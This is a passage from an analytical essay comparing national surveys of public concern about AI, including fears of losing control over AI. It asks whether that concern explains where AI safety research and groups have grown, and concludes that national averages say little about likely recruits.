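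### Views on catastrophic risk

None of these questions measures belief in the dangers that most AI safety programmes teach about. Someone who fears losing a call-centre job to AI may never have thought about AI escaping human control.

YouGov came closest by asking people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% in each of the nine countries chose robots or AI, far fewer than the 53% to 65% who chose nuclear war. The French and British figures therefore differ by at most seven percentage points, much too little to explain why London has so many more AI safety researchers than Paris. The question has a weakness, because someone could think AI quite likely to cause extinction and still rank three other causes above it.

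Public First polled more than 18,000 people in countries including India, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among their most common fears, and many described it as a major source of anxiety. The idea has evidently spread well beyond the AI safety community in Berkeley, though the published summary doesn't give this result by country.

Observers disagree about whether Japan is cautious or optimistic about technology, which may be because many people there are both. Pew found that 55% of Japanese adults were equally concerned and excited about AI. Their views were at least well informed, since 53% had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in the survey. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compared 29 countries and found that people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with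 driverless cars and robotic surgery. This gives some support to the idea that Japanese people have an affinity with machines, but people can be comfortable with robotic surgery and still want the robots checked first.

### Concern and growth went in opposite directions

Public concern about AI doesn't predict where AI safety groups have done well. Although Brazilians were more worried than Argentines, Argentina has the region's most established group. Italians and Greeks were among the most concerned in Europe, but neither country has a known equivalent of EffiSciences. India had the second-lowest concern in the Pew survey, but its two hubs produced the most projects in the June 2026 hackathon.

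The Philippines is an exception. It had the highest concern about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery of the 29 countries in the study by Bautista and colleagues. Safe AI Philippines, a volunteer group, has had unusual success with legislators, and public worry may have made politicians more willing to listen. But this is only one group, and others have had little success where people were almost as worried.

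In the eight countries with both a Pew figure and a figure for the growth in safety's share of AI research, safety's share tended to grow less where the public was more concerned. The rank correlation is about −0.9, where −1 would mean the two orders were exact opposites. The United States had the most concern and the least growth, and India the reverse.

The negative correlation probably arises because people in rich countries worry more about AI and those countries also had more safety research to begin with, so their percentages grew less. It is less likely that worry holds back safety research. The correlation becomes positive, at about 0.6, when the comparison uses safety's share of AI research over the whole period instead of its growth. This could slightly support the cultural explanation, because it would mean that worry leads countries to do more research on the problem. But researchers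 may also influence public worry. AI researchers issue most of their warnings in the US and Britain, and people there may worry more because they have heard them.

The timing rules out a simple causal reading because Pew interviewed people in 2025, after the articles were published between 2019 and 2024. A proper test would need a survey from before the growth, but few people had meaningful opinions about AI in 2018.

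### Why an average says little about a few hundred people

A small research field or a twenty-place bootcamp can attract enough people even where most of the public doesn't care about its subject. South Korea had the smallest share of worried adults in the survey, at 16%, but that is still roughly seven million people.

The surveys are also too small to measure how many people would consider a career in AI safety. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed about 1,200 adults in each country. If one adult in 100,000 would seriously consider such a career, Pew would have to repeat the survey about 85 times in a country to expect to interview one of them. This share could be ten times higher in France than in Japan without changing either country's results.

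Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI. More than 93% was among people living in the same country, so nationality is a poor predictor of what a person thinks about AI.

Attitudes to AI often differ more by age than by country. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *Concern and excitement about AI* that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the gap between the most and least worried countries in the survey.

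Likely recruits are mostly young, have degrees and know a lot about AI, and in many countries each of these traits is associated with less concern about it. In South Korea, for instance, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. National averages therefore probably overstate how worried computer science students are, in both Britain and France. Students who are enthusiastic about AI may still choose careers in AI safety, since people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to care whether it is safe.

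National surveys don't test the academic part of the cultural explanation. French professors may be reluctant to supervise work on catastrophic risk whatever the French public thinks, and professors in China took up frontier safety without any public consultation. A pollster could ask final-year computer science students in Paris, Tokyo, São Paulo and London whether they would accept a funded doctoral place in AI safety, and ask their professors whether they would supervise one. A few hundred answers from each city would reveal more about who might enter the field than another 50,000 from the general public.
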